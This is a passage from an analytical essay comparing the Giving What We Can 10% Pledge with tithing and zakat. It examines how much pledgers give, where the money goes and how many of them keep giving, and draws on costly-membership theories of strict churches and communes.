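| Release | None | Stopping, or leaving the church | None for a Muslim above the threshold | Permission from church authorities | An online form |

A Muslim with enough savings owes zakat without ever having agreed to it, and an Israelite farmer owed the tithe in the same way. A pledger, like a monk, takes on the commitment by making a promise. (Singer would say that the duty to give was there already, but people can sign the pledge without agreeing with him.)

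### An example

Suppose someone earns $50,000 a year and has $100,000 in savings. A tithe on gross income and the basic pledge would each be $5,000, and zakat on the savings would be $2,500.

The answer changes if the person has more wealth. Pledgers who include wealth give a tenth of their income or a percentage of their wealth, whichever is greater, and Giving What We Can's *What is “wealth” and how can I include it in my pledge?* uses 2.5% as its example. The table applies each rule to the same $50,000 income.

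| Wealth | Tithe | Zakat | Pledge on income alone | Pledge with 2.5% of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 in savings | $5,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $400,000 in savings | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 in savings and a $300,000 home without a mortgage | $5,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Zakat is 2.5% of taxable wealth and a tithe is 10% of income, so zakat is larger once that wealth exceeds four times a person's income. A Giving What We Can (GWWC) pledge that includes wealth therefore comes to roughly the larger of the two, except that GWWC counts houses and cars as wealth. The idea of including wealth came from Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conferences. GWWC's *Head of TED Chris Anderson signs new “Wealth Pledge”* (2024) points out that income is only a small fraction of what very rich people have, so a pledge based on income alone would commit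 them to giving little of their wealth.

### Who gets the money

The pledge differs most from a church tithe in where the money goes. A tithe largely pays for the giver's own congregation, including the minister's salary and the church's heating. Some of it reaches the poor, but the giver benefits from much of it.

Pledgers give mostly to programmes they will never use themselves. By March 2022, according to the University of Oxford, they had given $8.6 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, $3.7 million to two deworming programmes and $4.8 million to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in extreme poverty. GWWC later sorted pledge donations from 2020 to 2022 by cause, counting only organisations that had received more than $500,000. It found that 65% went to improving human wellbeing, 7% to animal welfare and 11% to "creating a better future", which includes preventing global catastrophes.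 The other 17% went to several causes at once or to causes it couldn't identify.

That breakdown doesn't separately list gifts for building the effective altruism movement. They probably fall mainly in the last group, in which case they were less than a fifth of the total. GWWC's costs also put a rough limit on how much pledgers might be spending on the organisation that recruits them. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimates that GWWC generated $24 million for effective charities over two years, at $6 for every dollar it spent, so its costs were about $4 million. Over the same period, pledgers recorded about $63 million in donations that Whitfield could classify, excluding the very largest donors. Even if pledgers had paid all of GWWC's costs, that would have been about 6% of their giving, and most churches could not run on that share of their members'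 tithes.

Whitfield also estimates that 77% of pledge donations go to highly effective charities. Whitfield classified the 100 organisations that received the most pledge money and a random sample of 30 others. About 91% of the money given to the top 100 went to highly effective charities, compared with 52% in the random sample, which made 82.5% overall. Whitfield then assumed that donations GWWC had no record of were half as likely to qualify, which lowered the estimate to 77%.

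Under GWWC's own standard, a charity qualifies if GWWC recommends or supports it, an evaluator such as GiveWell recommends it, or it makes an important contribution to "the effective giving ecosystem", for example by raising money for other charities. So the 77% mainly measures how far pledgers agree with the movement's evaluators, and it includes some of the movement's own institutions. When Whitfield counted only charities that GWWC recommended, the share fell to 50%, partly because GWWC had cut its list from more than 30 charities and funds to about ten.

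Some causes also blur the line between members and outsiders. A child who sleeps under a bednet is plainly an outsider, but a donation for research on AI risk may pay the salary of someone who goes to the same conferences as the donor. Still, most pledge money goes to global health and poverty, so the pledge looks less like a church tithe than like zakat or *maaser kesafim*, the Jewish custom of giving a tenth of one's income to charity. Zakat is more restricted, though, because most classical jurists reserved it almost entirely for Muslims.

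### Why a tenth?

Ord said when he founded Giving What We Can that he had no religious motive. The organization's *Why is the 🔸10% Pledge 10%?* says a tenth is significant but within reach of most people in rich countries. It also cites the "strong historical connection" to tithing in Judaism and Christianity, and mentions zakat as a similar practice. People can adopt a familiar number without the belief behind it, much as secular countries kept the seven-day week.

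In a 2022 interview quoted in the philosopher Amy Berg's *Why Ten Percent?* (2023), MacAskill said there is no "privileged stopping point, philosophically" until people are doing almost everything they can. He called 10% "totally arbitrary" and asked why it shouldn't be 9 or 11. But 10% is a round number, and he thought people could manage it. If GWWC asked for 1%, he said, it would probably get what people were giving anyway.

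The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more psychological reason in *Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable* (2014). He was writing for people who felt guilty about not doing enough political activism, and he pointed out that this guilt has no natural limit. A person who attends every protest still hasn't cured malaria, and someone who gives a lot to charity could always give more. Alexander thought that if people must give away everything to be good, they will "sit around feeling very guilty" and do nothing, but that many will give ten percent if the community tells them "You have discharged your moral duty if you give ten percent or more".

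He thought agreeing on a number mattered more than which number it was. He called 10% a Schelling point, a game theory term for an option people settle on because they expect others to do the same. The number was round, GWWC already used it, and he joked that it was "divinely ordained". He also calculated that if everyone in the world gave a tenth, charities would receive about $7 trillion a year, while he put the cost of ending global poverty at $100 billion a year. He therefore reasoned that a person who gives a tenth has done their share and isn't at fault if others haven't.

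The relief Alexander offers is the most religious thing about the pledge, even though his argument doesn't involve God. He quotes a similar promise from Jesus, that "my yoke is easy and my burden is light". The argument seems to work for some people. One reader commented that the essay had introduced them to EA and convinced them of it, although they didn't think it was the best argument.

But a fixed line can also create guilt. *What to do if you’re worried that you don’t give enough* describes a couple with a young child who both worked for non-profits on short-term contracts. They were anxious because they couldn't afford to take the pledge. Alexander's argument relieves people who can reach 10%, and these two were already doing a lot of good in another way. (Alexander would probably tell them to count it, since he thinks people can replace some of their giving with other work that does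 as much good.)

### Does a fixed share fit with doing the most good?

Berg thinks effective altruists are strict about where people give but relaxed about how much. They would say that a donor who funds guide dog training could do more good by preventing blindness in poor countries, yet they accept a round number for the amount with little argument. Berg considers six defences of this difference and doesn't think any fully succeeds.

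One defence is that "as effective as possible" is a clear standard for choosing charities, while any limit on how much to give has to be arbitrary. Berg replies that effective altruists disagree about which charities are best. Many are also utilitarians, who believe people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing. Their theory does set a limit, the one in Singer's strong principle, and for most of them it is far above 10%.

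A more practical defence is that asking for more would put people off. The philosopher Ben Sachs suspects the opposite, that people who accept a demanding standard will fudge it a little but still give more than they would have under an easy one. His main evidence is an experiment in which people who could cheat for small payments did so, but only slightly. Berg isn't persuaded, and a one-off test does seem very different from a lifetime of donations. People who cheat for ten cents might cheat much more when thousands of dollars are at stake.

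MacAskill prefers to describe EA as a project that people may take up, rather than an obligation. GWWC found anecdotally early on that more people pledged when it presented giving as an opportunity. But in a 2017 survey, more than 56% of effective altruists said they thought of EA as a duty. Effective altruists also criticise outsiders, as Singer did when the entertainment billionaire David Geffen gave a fortune to Lincoln Center, a performing arts complex in New York. People don't criticise others for not taking up a project such as softball. Berg also asks why, if EA were only a project, someone couldn't choose to spend 5% on it rather than 10%.

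MacAskill also argues that the movement should concentrate on finding out how to do good, because philosophers have paid less attention to that than to how much people owe. Berg replies that almost anyone who has heard of EA can donate something, while few can run a randomised trial.

The philosopher Theron Pummer offers a compromise. Suppose one runaway trolley will kill one person and another will kill a hundred, and you can stop only one of them, by losing an arm. Pummer thinks you don't have to give up your arm, but if you do, you must save the hundred. In the same way, people may keep money that would be a sacrifice to give up, but if they decide to give it, they must give effectively. Berg thinks this view is too demanding for people who reject the idea that they should maximise the good, and not demanding enough for those who accept it.

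The last defence is that giving away more than 10% would alienate people from their own lives. Berg points out that the choice of charity can also alienate them. A parent whose child had cancer might feel less alienated giving 20% to cancer research than 10% to treating parasitic worms.

Berg concludes that effective altruists should probably ask for more. The argument is good against treating 10% as the limit of anyone's duty, but weaker against using 10% in a public pledge. If pledgers have similar incomes and are equally likely to keep their promise, the total they give is proportional to the number who sign multiplied by the percentage. Raising the pledge from 10% to 20% would therefore bring in more money only if more than half as many people signed. Very few people have taken the Further Pledge, which suggests that numbers fall quickly as the demand rises. It isn't a fair test of a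 20% pledge, though, because it is much more demanding and GWWC puts most of its effort into the main pledge.

An early pledger, jefftk (2011), made much the same distinction in *How Much Should You Give?* He thought 10% probably made the most sense for persuading other people, because it is simple and doesn't require them to change their lives radically. But he thought a strict utilitarian would have to give as much as possible without burning out, and admitted he wasn't willing to go that far.

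He also saw that a percentage can give odd results. A programmer who could earn $70,000 but prefers to wash dishes for $16,000 would owe $1,600 instead of $7,000, even though the need for the money hasn't changed. Basing the pledge on potential income would fix this, but someone would have to estimate what the dishwasher could have earned with more training, such as a law degree. A flat 10% also leaves people who already live comfortably with far more to spend on themselves if their income triples.

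A fixed share can therefore be a good rule to promote even if it doesn't describe what each person owes. The pledge differs from the tithe mainly because an effective altruist lacks the reason to think a tenth is enough that someone has who believes God asked for it, although many Christians would disagree that a tenth is enough. *How much does morality require you to give* ridicules the idea that a person who gives 9.9% is a moral monster while one who gives 10.1% has done more than they needed to. Alexander's claim that 10% fulfills the duty is best understood as a useful convention. He nearly says so himself, since he thinks people should define a "good person" in whatever way gets the most money to charity.

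### Giving in public

Giving What We Can's *Why are the names of pledged members made public?* compares the public list of pledgers to a petition or a demonstration. It adds that being open helps members keep their commitment and feel part of a community, and that these benefits outweigh those of modesty.

Some people who sympathise with EA find the orange diamond holier-than-thou and compare it to wearing a cross. The complaint has more force on the EA Forum, where almost everyone already knows what the diamond means, so it mostly shows who hasn't signed, including people with a good reason not to. On LinkedIn, a diamond may introduce a colleague to an idea that is new to them, though the evidence that diamonds persuade strangers is mostly anecdotal so far.

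Religious people have long argued about whether to give publicly. In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus tells his followers not to let their left hand know what their right hand is doing when they give to the needy. The Quran says that it is good to give openly and better to give to the poor in secret. Christians and Muslims have both worried that a donor who wants admiration is giving to get something in return.

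Christians for Impact takes this objection seriously, but replies that people can't follow an example they never hear about. It says "Giving Half", an article by Julia Wise about her own donations, has inspired hundreds of people. It also tells Christians they can pledge anonymously, "between you and God". The first reply is reasonable if the Gospel's warning is about motives, since Jesus condemns people who give *in order to* be seen. In the same sermon, he tells his listeners to let others see their good works and praise God for them. But an onlooker can't easily tell a donor who wants to set an example from one who wants applause, and the donor may not be sure either. An anonymous pledge avoids this problem, but does nothing to change what other people think is normal.

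### Religious effective altruists

Roser and Riedener cite a survey of effective altruists in which 86% described themselves as non-religious, agnostic or atheist. But the movement also has groups for Christians, Jews and Buddhists, and Christians for Impact counts more than 500 people in the Christian group.

The philosopher Lara Buchak, who is a Christian, writes in the foreword to Roser and Riedener's volume that when she first heard of effective altruism, she assumed it was a Christian movement. It seemed to follow Jesus's advice to a rich man to sell his possessions and give the money to the poor. She then found that many Christians were suspicious of it. Some thought that counting lives saved per dollar left no room to love a neighbour as an individual. Others disliked the movement's more futuristic side, which seemed to look for salvation in human progress.

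Buchak thinks religious commitment and effective altruism can compete because each can become the aim around which a person organises their life. This is truer of the movement's most dedicated members than of people who only donate. She also thinks that committed religious people and effective altruists both reject the ordinary way of living in rich countries and want people to care much more about those outside their own social circle.

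Other contributors to the volume disagree about how well the two fit together. Roser believes Christians can accept all of EA's core commitments and that its methods help them live out their faith, but he sees a tension between EA's aim of taking control of the world's problems and the Christian's trust in God. David Manheim argues that Orthodox Jews can use EA's research to inform their decisions about charity, but not to override Jewish law. Calvin Baker writes that Buddhists share EA's concern for all sentient beings but disagree with effective altruists about what would help those beings most, because in Buddhism the highest good is to escape the cycle of rebirth.

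Christian pledgers can handle some of these tensions themselves, because they choose where their money goes. Christians for Impact tells them they may give to a missionary charity if they believe it does the most good. That fits the wording of the pledge, though GWWC's evaluators might not count such a gift as highly effective. Other believers keep the two commitments separate. jefftk knew people who gave 10% to their church and another 10% to charities with greater need.

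## How many people keep the pledge

The evidence suggests that fewer than half of pledgers may be giving anything to highly effective charities in a typical year, although the estimate is shaky. If the pledge bound people as firmly as a religious duty, most would still be giving years after they signed. Churches that teach tithing can tell their members that God commands it, and a few withhold privileges from people who don't pay, while GWWC can only appeal to a promise.

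GWWC automatically records gifts that pledgers make through its website, and pledgers can enter their other gifts on a personal dashboard. Entering these gifts is optional, so the records miss some donations. They have also included donations that were never made, because some pledgers set up a recurring entry on the dashboard, stop giving and forget to cancel it. Until recently, GWWC went on counting these entries. Whitfield estimates that recurring entries, whether or not the gifts were made, account for about 20% of the pledge donations recorded for 2023 and 2024. GWWC now counts a recurring entry only if the pledger has confirmed it within the past 12 months.

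### The first few years

Whitfield's evaluation, published in June 2025, includes a model of how recording declines. P(t) is the share of pledgers who record at least one donation in a given year, and t is the number of years since they signed:

P(t) = c + (y₀ − c) × (1 − r)^t

The share of pledgers who record something starts at 59% in the first year (y₀) and falls towards a floor of 28% (c). The gap between the current share and the floor shrinks by 48% each year (r). After one year, 52% of the initial gap is left, or 16 percentage points, so the share is 44%.

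The table compares the model with what people who pledged from 2013 to 2023 actually did, using the cohort data Giving What We Can published with the evaluation.

| Years since signing | Model | Actual share recording | Pledgers in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 60% | 8,427 |
| 1 | 44% | 43% | 7,856 |
| 2 | 36% | 38% | 6,388 |
| 3 | 32% | 33% | 5,181 |
| 5 | 29% | 28% | 3,642 |
| 10 | 28% | 28% | 110 |

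Whitfield estimates a new pledger's lifetime giving by multiplying these shares by $8,491, the average annual amount among recent pledgers who record any donations. New pledgers are about 30 on average, so Whitfield assumes they have 35 years until they retire. P(t) adds up to about 10.4 over that period, which means the average pledger records donations in about 10.4 of the 35 years. Multiplying this by $8,491 gives roughly $88,000. Whitfield then adds 14% for unrecorded donations, which brings the total to about $100,000.

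Most of that money depends on the constant 28% floor, which over 35 years makes up 9.7 of the 10.4 years. The higher rates just after signing add only 0.7. The data stop at year ten. In the model, about $32,000 of the recorded giving falls in years that GWWC has observed for at least some pledgers, and the other $57,000 falls in years that none of these cohorts has reached.

GWWC's earlier evaluation, covering 2020 to 2022, found that average giving per pledger did not fall over time, because those who kept recording donations gave more and made up for those who stopped. With more data, Whitfield cut the estimate of recorded lifetime giving from about $136,000 to $88,000.

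### Is there really a floor?

The pledger jefftk, whose wife was once GWWC's president, charted the earlier evaluation's data in *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*. He also saw a steep early drop, but he thought recording then kept falling by about 2–6% a year. He noticed that people who signed from about 2015 onwards dropped off faster than earlier members.

The newer cohort data look more like his description than like a floor. Of the 960 people in the 2016 cohort, 34% recorded a donation in their third year and 27% in their eighth, a fall of about 4.5% a year. The 2015 and 2017 cohorts declined at similar rates. The combined figures look flatter partly because different cohorts contribute to different years. For example, only 23% of the 2018 cohort recorded a donation in their sixth year, which lowers the sixth-year average, but they had not yet reached their seventh year, so the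 seventh-year average excludes them.

Over 35 years, it matters a lot whether the share levels off after year five. If it fell by 4% a year instead, recorded lifetime giving would be about $61,000, other things being equal.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, found that pledgers drop out faster than Whitfield had estimated the year before, but that those who stay give more over time. The two effects roughly cancel out, so GWWC still expects about $100,000 from the average new pledger, with more of the money coming from fewer people.

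Newer members are more likely to record a donation in their first year. About 71% of people who signed in 2020 and 2021 did so, compared with 46–48% of those who signed from 2015 to 2017. One reader of jefftk's charts suggested that this is because more new pledgers now donate through GWWC's website, which records their gifts automatically.

### The people who recorded nothing

About 8,100 people with active pledges had signed before 2023. Giving What We Can recorded 2023 donations from 2,844 of them, or 35%. The other 5,300 or so may have given without reporting it, or not given at all.

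Some pledgers who didn't report their donations were still giving. Several said so in replies to *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, including one who had kept the pledge for ten years and barely reported anything. Another said that reporting didn't feel like "a core part of the pledge". But people who read and comment on charts about pledge attrition are probably more committed than most pledgers.

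Whitfield used a survey to try to find out about the rest. Only about 10% of the non-recorders in the sample replied, compared with 37% of everyone else. Of the 48 non-recorders who replied, 20 confirmed that they had given nothing to highly effective charities in 2023, and 28 said they had given something. The average unrecorded amount across all 48 was $4,500. If all 5,300 non-recorders were like these 48, they would have given about $24 million in unrecorded donations, nearly as much as the $28 million GWWC knew about. Whitfield found this hard to believe and suspected that people who had donated were more willing to answer.

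So GWWC wrote again to 50 of the non-recorders who hadn't replied, and followed up with 25 of them on LinkedIn. All six people who gave a figure said they had donated nothing. Two more said they had donated but didn't say how much, and one of them wasn't sure how much of it had gone to highly effective charities. Whitfield left both out of the calculation.

If the six are typical of everyone who ignored the first survey, hardly any non-recorders were giving. A little over half of the 10% who replied had donated, and none of the other 90%, which makes about 5% of all non-recorders. Non-recorders were 65% of pledgers, so they add roughly 3 percentage points to the 35% who recorded something. On this estimate just under 40% of pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. (The evaluation's next sentence gets this backwards and refers to 40% who may *not* be donating. By its own arithmetic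 the figure should be about 60%.)

The estimate rests on six people, and it moves a long way under other reasonable assumptions about those who didn't reply.

| Share of first-round non-respondents who gave | Implied share of all pledgers who gave in 2023 |
|---|---|
| None, as in the six follow-up answers | Just under 40% |
| 25%, if the two people without figures count as donors | 53% |
| 46%, the most that six zeros out of six can statistically allow | 66% |
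| 58%, the same as those who replied the first time | 73% |

The 46% comes from a 95% confidence interval, and Whitfield thinks the truth is much closer to zero. Donors would also have been more willing to answer the second request, so if there were many of them, at least one would probably have been among the six. That is a good argument against the bottom two rows, but it is less convincing against the second row, because Whitfield admits that one of the two excluded people could plausibly count as a donor. Between 40% and 50% seems a fair guess.

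Even this estimate doesn't show what share of people keep the pledge, because it counts any gift to a highly effective charity. Someone who earned $60,000 and gave $50 is included. It also counts every recorded gift, though some of the recurring entries probably aren't real. But it leaves out people who gave a tenth to charities that GWWC doesn't rate, and those who skipped 2023 and mean to make it up later, which the pledge allows. GWWC says it has no reliable estimate of how many people are fulfilling their pledge.

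### The number on the website

GWWC therefore publicly counts many more pledgers than it can show are giving. In 2025 a critic who had analysed its data complained that its website described nearly 10,000 lifetime members as part of a "giving community". He argued that readers would assume the great majority were keeping their pledge, and that GWWC should say only how many people had signed. He had earlier found that about a third of pledgers, including trial pledgers, had never reported a donation.

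GWWC replied that the statement was accurate because it referred to how many people had taken pledges, not how many were keeping them. It said that the pledge had never required members to record their donations, and that some of the most engaged members didn't. GWWC also saw no reason to think a typical reader would assume 90% were giving.

The reply is right about the literal meaning. But the page that lists the pledgers is called *A powerful community of effective givers*, and most visitors would surely assume that the people listed give. GWWC deserves credit for publishing the awkward figures in its own evaluations. It could easily show on the members page how many pledgers recorded a donation last year.

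### How people stop

Few people resign from the 10% Pledge, but many lapse without resigning. According to Giving What We Can, 1,450 people took the pledge in 2023 and 2024, and 103 pledges ended. Of the 979 people who started a pledge in 2016, about 960 still had one in 2025, but only 258 recorded a donation in their eighth year.

Most people who answered Whitfield's follow-up survey said either that they intended to donate in future or that they hadn't had the income in 2023. They may not have thought they had left. Whitfield warns that people who have given up on the pledge altogether were probably the least likely to answer, so the survey can't show how many there are.

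Age may help explain why some people stop keeping the pledge. Half of the people who signed in 2016 were under 25. Students owe very little, and it is probably easy at that age to promise a tenth of a salary they don't earn yet. They owe more later, around the time they start paying rent and perhaps raising children. This is a guess, since the records don't include reasons, but it would explain why people stop without ever deciding to.

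About one Trial Pledge in ten leads to a 10% Pledge, and Giving What We Can reports that people who make this switch keep the 10% Pledge at a much higher rate than the average pledger. This finding is the main reason it raised its estimate of a Trial Pledge's value from $2,000 to $5,000 in extra donations to effective charities.

Practice might make giving easier to keep up, but there is probably also a selection effect. People who switch from a trial to the 10% Pledge have already tried giving and chosen to continue. Those who disliked it could let the trial run out without ever counting as lapsed members of the 10% Pledge. If GWWC required everyone to do a trial first, retention would probably rise even if the trial changed nobody's behaviour.

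### Churchgoers and billionaires

Lifetime promises about money are hard to keep, so a retention rate of 30% or 40% isn't as poor as it sounds. Most American Christians also give far less than a tenth, but unlike pledgers who stop giving, most of them never promised to give that much. GWWC still resembles an ordinary congregation that teaches tithing, because many members accept the standard and a minority give most of the money. In 2023, 18 large donors accounted for 22% of the pledge money in GWWC's records, even after GWWC excluded people who averaged more than $1 million a year.

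The Giving Pledge for billionaires is harder to compare because it has no annual test. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) explains that he and Bill and Melinda Gates were asking rich Americans to promise at least half of their wealth. He himself promised to give more than 99%, during his lifetime or at death. A signer who has given little so far may therefore be keeping the pledge, and nobody can be sure until the estate is settled.

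Signing a pledge is also an imperfect guide to how much someone gives. *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) reports that Soros has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune, a larger share than the billionaires who signed. This is only one case, but it shows that people can give generously without a pledge, and that a list of signers can leave out some of the most generous donors.

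Buffett wrote that his family would "give up nothing we need or want" by keeping his promise, while people who put money in a collection plate go without films and dinners out. By that standard, the 10% Pledge is much closer to the collection plate. Each year, pledgers have to find the money again and have a new chance to stop.

### Pressure and control

Two years after signing, about six in ten pledgers record no donations, and GWWC leaves their names on its public list. When it emails them to ask how much they gave, most don't reply. These records don't suggest that the movement controls its members, as some critics think. Whitfield suspects that people find it unpleasant to admit they haven't kept the pledge, so they may well feel some guilt, but it doesn't seem strong enough to make them donate or even reply.

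The low number of resignations could be a sign of pressure, with people afraid to leave publicly, but it could also result from people forgetting about the pledge. Someone who stopped giving in 2018 and hears from GWWC a few times a year has little reason to look for the resignation form.

Whitfield asked pledgers how much less they would have donated if they had never come across GWWC. Assuming it had half as much influence on people who didn't respond, Whitfield estimated that GWWC caused about 33% of pledge donations, and only 14% of those from the largest donors. People can't really know what they would have given otherwise, and some may have exaggerated GWWC's influence to be polite. But if the answers are even roughly right, the pledge mostly attracts people who would have given a good deal anyway.

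These figures are weak evidence against the comparison with religion, because many believers neglect their religious duties, and a church whose members ignore its teaching on money is still a church. They are better evidence against the narrower claim that the pledge strongly influences the people who take it.

The retention figures also average over thousands of people, many of whom may never have met another pledger. Almost all of GWWC's staff have taken the pledge, and someone whose colleagues and friends have all done the same might find it much harder to stop than someone who signed up alone online. A fairer test of social pressure would compare retention between people who work and live within the movement and people who only donate.

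## Costly membership and what holds strict groups together

Pledgers who stop giving lose very little, whereas people who stop meeting the demands of the strictest churches and communes can lose their friends and their home. It seems odd that anyone would join such a group when easier ones are available, and odder still that demanding groups have often outlasted easygoing ones.

The economist Laurence Iannaccone, in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), explained costly membership without assuming that members are irrational. He treated religion as a club good, a benefit that members produce together and only members enjoy. Each person who takes part makes the group more valuable to the others. Hymns sound better when the whole congregation sings, and a member who falls ill gets more help if the others are reliable.

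Groups like this attract free riders. Someone can turn up at Christmas, enjoy the singing and ask the church for help after losing a job, without doing anything for anyone else. As free riders multiply, the keen members get less in return for their effort. Church leaders would like to admit only sincere people, but they can't observe sincerity directly, only behavior such as wearing unusual clothes or refusing a drink.

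Iannaccone and Berman, in *Religious extremism*, describe two ways such apparently pointless demands help a group. They put off half-hearted people, who don't value the group enough to accept ridicule for it. They also make life outside the group less attractive, so the people who stay put more into it. For someone who has given up films, dancing and "worldly" friends, a church social may be "the highlight of the week". The sociology blog post *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) sums up the message as "fish or cut bait". In "Why Strict Churches Are Strong" (1994), Iannaccone used the same argument to explain why strict congregations get more time and money from their members.

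### A worked example

Suppose ten people meet regularly to sing and to help one another out. Five are keen and put in ten hours a month each, while the other five are half-hearted and put in two. Each member's benefit depends on the average number of hours members put in. Keen members value each hour of that average at $10 and half-hearted members at $3. The average is six hours, so membership is worth $60 a month to a keen member and $18 to a half-hearted one.

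The group then makes everyone wear a ridiculous hat in public, which costs each member $30 a month in embarrassment and missed evenings elsewhere. The half-hearted members leave, because they were getting only $18 from the group. The average contribution rises to ten hours, so each keen member now gets $100, or $70 after subtracting the $30. That is $10 more than before, even though the hats are useless. If the keen members also put in two more hours each because they now go out less, they are $30 better off in total.

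| | No hats | Hats, same hours | Hats, longer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 keen, 5 half-hearted | 5 keen | 5 keen |
| Average hours | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Value to a keen member | $60 | $100 | $120 |
| Cost of the hat | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| Net value to a keen member | $60 | $70 | $90 |
| Net value to all ten people | $390 | $350 | $450 |

The hat has to cost at least about $26, or at least one half-hearted person would want to stay. If it cost more than $40 and nobody put in extra hours, the keen members would be better off without it. In the middle column, the keen members gain only because others lose more.

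Iannaccone and his colleagues later tested the idea on people who shared no beliefs. In their experiment, which Oxford University Press (2013) describes on its blog, participants chose a group and then decided how much money to keep and how much to contribute. Contributions grew and benefited the whole group, but each person could do better by keeping their money and relying on what others contributed. In the "high sacrifice" groups, people got only 55 cents for each dollar they kept. Free riders tended to avoid these groups, and those who did join had less reason to hold money back. So sacrifice can help a group even without a God, leader or friendship, at least in a laboratory session of about an hour.

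### The evidence from communes

Communes are a good place to look for the same effect outside the laboratory, because they can't survive unless members share the work. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, in *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), distinguished three kinds of commitment: to staying in the group, to the other members, and to the group's rules. Her 1972 book, *Commitment and Community*, described six mechanisms that produce commitment, two for each kind.

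Communes gave people reasons to stay by asking for *sacrifice*, such as going without alcohol or sex, and *investment*, such as handing over property they wouldn't get back. *Renunciation* loosened members' ties to outsiders, and sometimes to their own spouses and children, while *communion*, through shared work and meals, tied them to one another. *Mortification* included confession and mutual criticism, which taught members to judge themselves by the group's standards. *Transcendence* was members' sense of belonging to something greater than themselves.

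Kanter compared 30 American communes from before the Civil War and counted one as successful if it lasted at least 25 years. Nine did, and they had used more of these mechanisms than the 21 that failed. But all nine were religious, so it is hard to separate the effect of the mechanisms from that of religion. When the sociologist John Hall reanalysed her data in 1988, he found that commitment was associated with a common ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers.

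*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) reports another problem with the coding, raised by an earlier critic. Kanter counted a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any point. A commune that lasted 70 years had much more time to try celibacy than one that collapsed after three, so survival may partly explain why communes had these mechanisms, rather than the mechanisms explaining why they survived. Survival is also not always good. *Commitment and Community*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Kanter's book, points out that some communes became dangerous to their members and to other people.

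Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, used historical records of 83 nineteenth-century communes for a more direct test. They counted the restrictions and rituals that each commune imposed, on the theory that these would be too burdensome for people who were only pretending to be committed. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many as secular ones. The religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but demanding more made no apparent difference to how long secular communes lasted.

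One possible reason is that members of a secular commune can ask whether a rule against meat or private property is worth the trouble, and drop it if they decide it isn't. Believers who think God made the rule have less room to question it. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge suggested a similar difference in rewards. Secular communes promise a better life now, so members soon notice if they don't get one, whereas religious communes can promise it after death. Sosis and Bressler may also have studied too few very demanding secular communes to detect an effect.

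Later evidence is less favourable to the idea that costly membership holds groups together. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006), followed 454 modern communes from a 1995 directory and found that 85 had disbanded by 2000. About 86% of religious communes survived, compared with 78% of the others, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for size, age, land ownership and several other features. Communes that charged a joining fee survived slightly more often than those that didn't (88% against 83%), and income sharing made almost no difference (83% against 84%). Larger communes, older communes and those that owned their land seemed more likely to survive.

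These results don't refute Iannaccone. The full analysis covered only 233 communes. Its best estimate was that a joining fee doubled the odds of survival, but this was so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero. A joining fee also differs from a requirement to wear ridiculous clothing, because it gives the group useful money and doesn't embarrass members. The directory also left out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are some of the strictest communal groups.

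Rubin and colleagues thought survival was the wrong measure of a community's success. They surveyed present-day communities, got 215 usable responses, and concluded that the way a community makes decisions matters more to its success than anything else. But they measured success with 13 questions about members' satisfaction with the decision-making process, so the conclusion is close to circular.

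*The Debate*, an essay on the blog Bet On It, makes the more basic complaint that Iannaccone's theory is about group membership rather than religion. Nearly all of it would apply to a fraternity or a chess club, and it passes over doctrine, the most obvious thing that religions have and fraternities lack. This generality makes the theory useful for understanding effective altruism (EA), but it also means that EA could work like a strict church without being a religion. The complaint about doctrine does have some support from Sosis and Bressler, who found that demanding rules were associated with groups lasting longer only where members also had a faith.

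### Is the pledge a price of admission?

The 10% Pledge doesn't work like the hats, because people don't have to take it to get anything from other members. Anyone can post on the EA Forum, join a local group or apply to a conference without pledging. The Latter-day Saints' rule that only full tithe-payers may enter the temple is much closer to what Iannaccone described.

The pledge also differs from a strict group in that its benefits go to strangers rather than members. Suppose five pledgers give $5,000 a year each and another five give only $100 each, so charities get $25,500. If Giving What We Can (GWWC) drove out the second five, charities would lose $500 and the first five would gain nothing. Half-hearted donors still add to the total, unlike half-hearted singers, who make a choir worse for everyone in it. Such donors could harm only the pledge's reputation, since a public promise means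 less if people know that many signers don't keep it.

The pledge must screen out some people who aren't serious, because a tenth of income is a lot of money. But signing is free, students can postpone most of the giving for years, and members who record no donations stay on the list. Anyone can put an orange diamond next to their name. A decade of donation receipts would be convincing evidence of commitment, but GWWC doesn't ask for them.

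The pledge carries little stigma either. Some people find the diamond smug, and after Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud and the White House's attacks it may invite awkward questions. But displaying it is optional, and many people admire those who give to charity. More importantly, giving money away doesn't make outside activities more expensive relative to the group's own. The pledge works like an income tax, rather than the tax on outside activities that a sect's prohibitions effectively impose. A pledger who gives $5,000 has less to spend on both a film with colleagues and a train to an EA conference, whereas a ban on films would affect only the evening with colleagues.

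GWWC is therefore extremely lenient by the standards of this literature, and it should be, given its aim of getting as much money as possible to good charities. A student who gives 1% today may give 10% in ten years.

### Costs that might bind more tightly

A minority of effective altruists give up much more than a tenth of their income, and some of their sacrifices look more like the demands of a strict group than the pledge does.

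Career changes are probably the most important. A lawyer who leaves a firm to spend six years on wild animal welfare builds skills and a reputation that few employers outside the movement will value. These are an investment in Kanter's sense, because the lawyer would lose some of their value by leaving the movement. Past donations don't tie a pledger to the movement in this way, because the money went to someone else and the pledger loses no stake in it by leaving.

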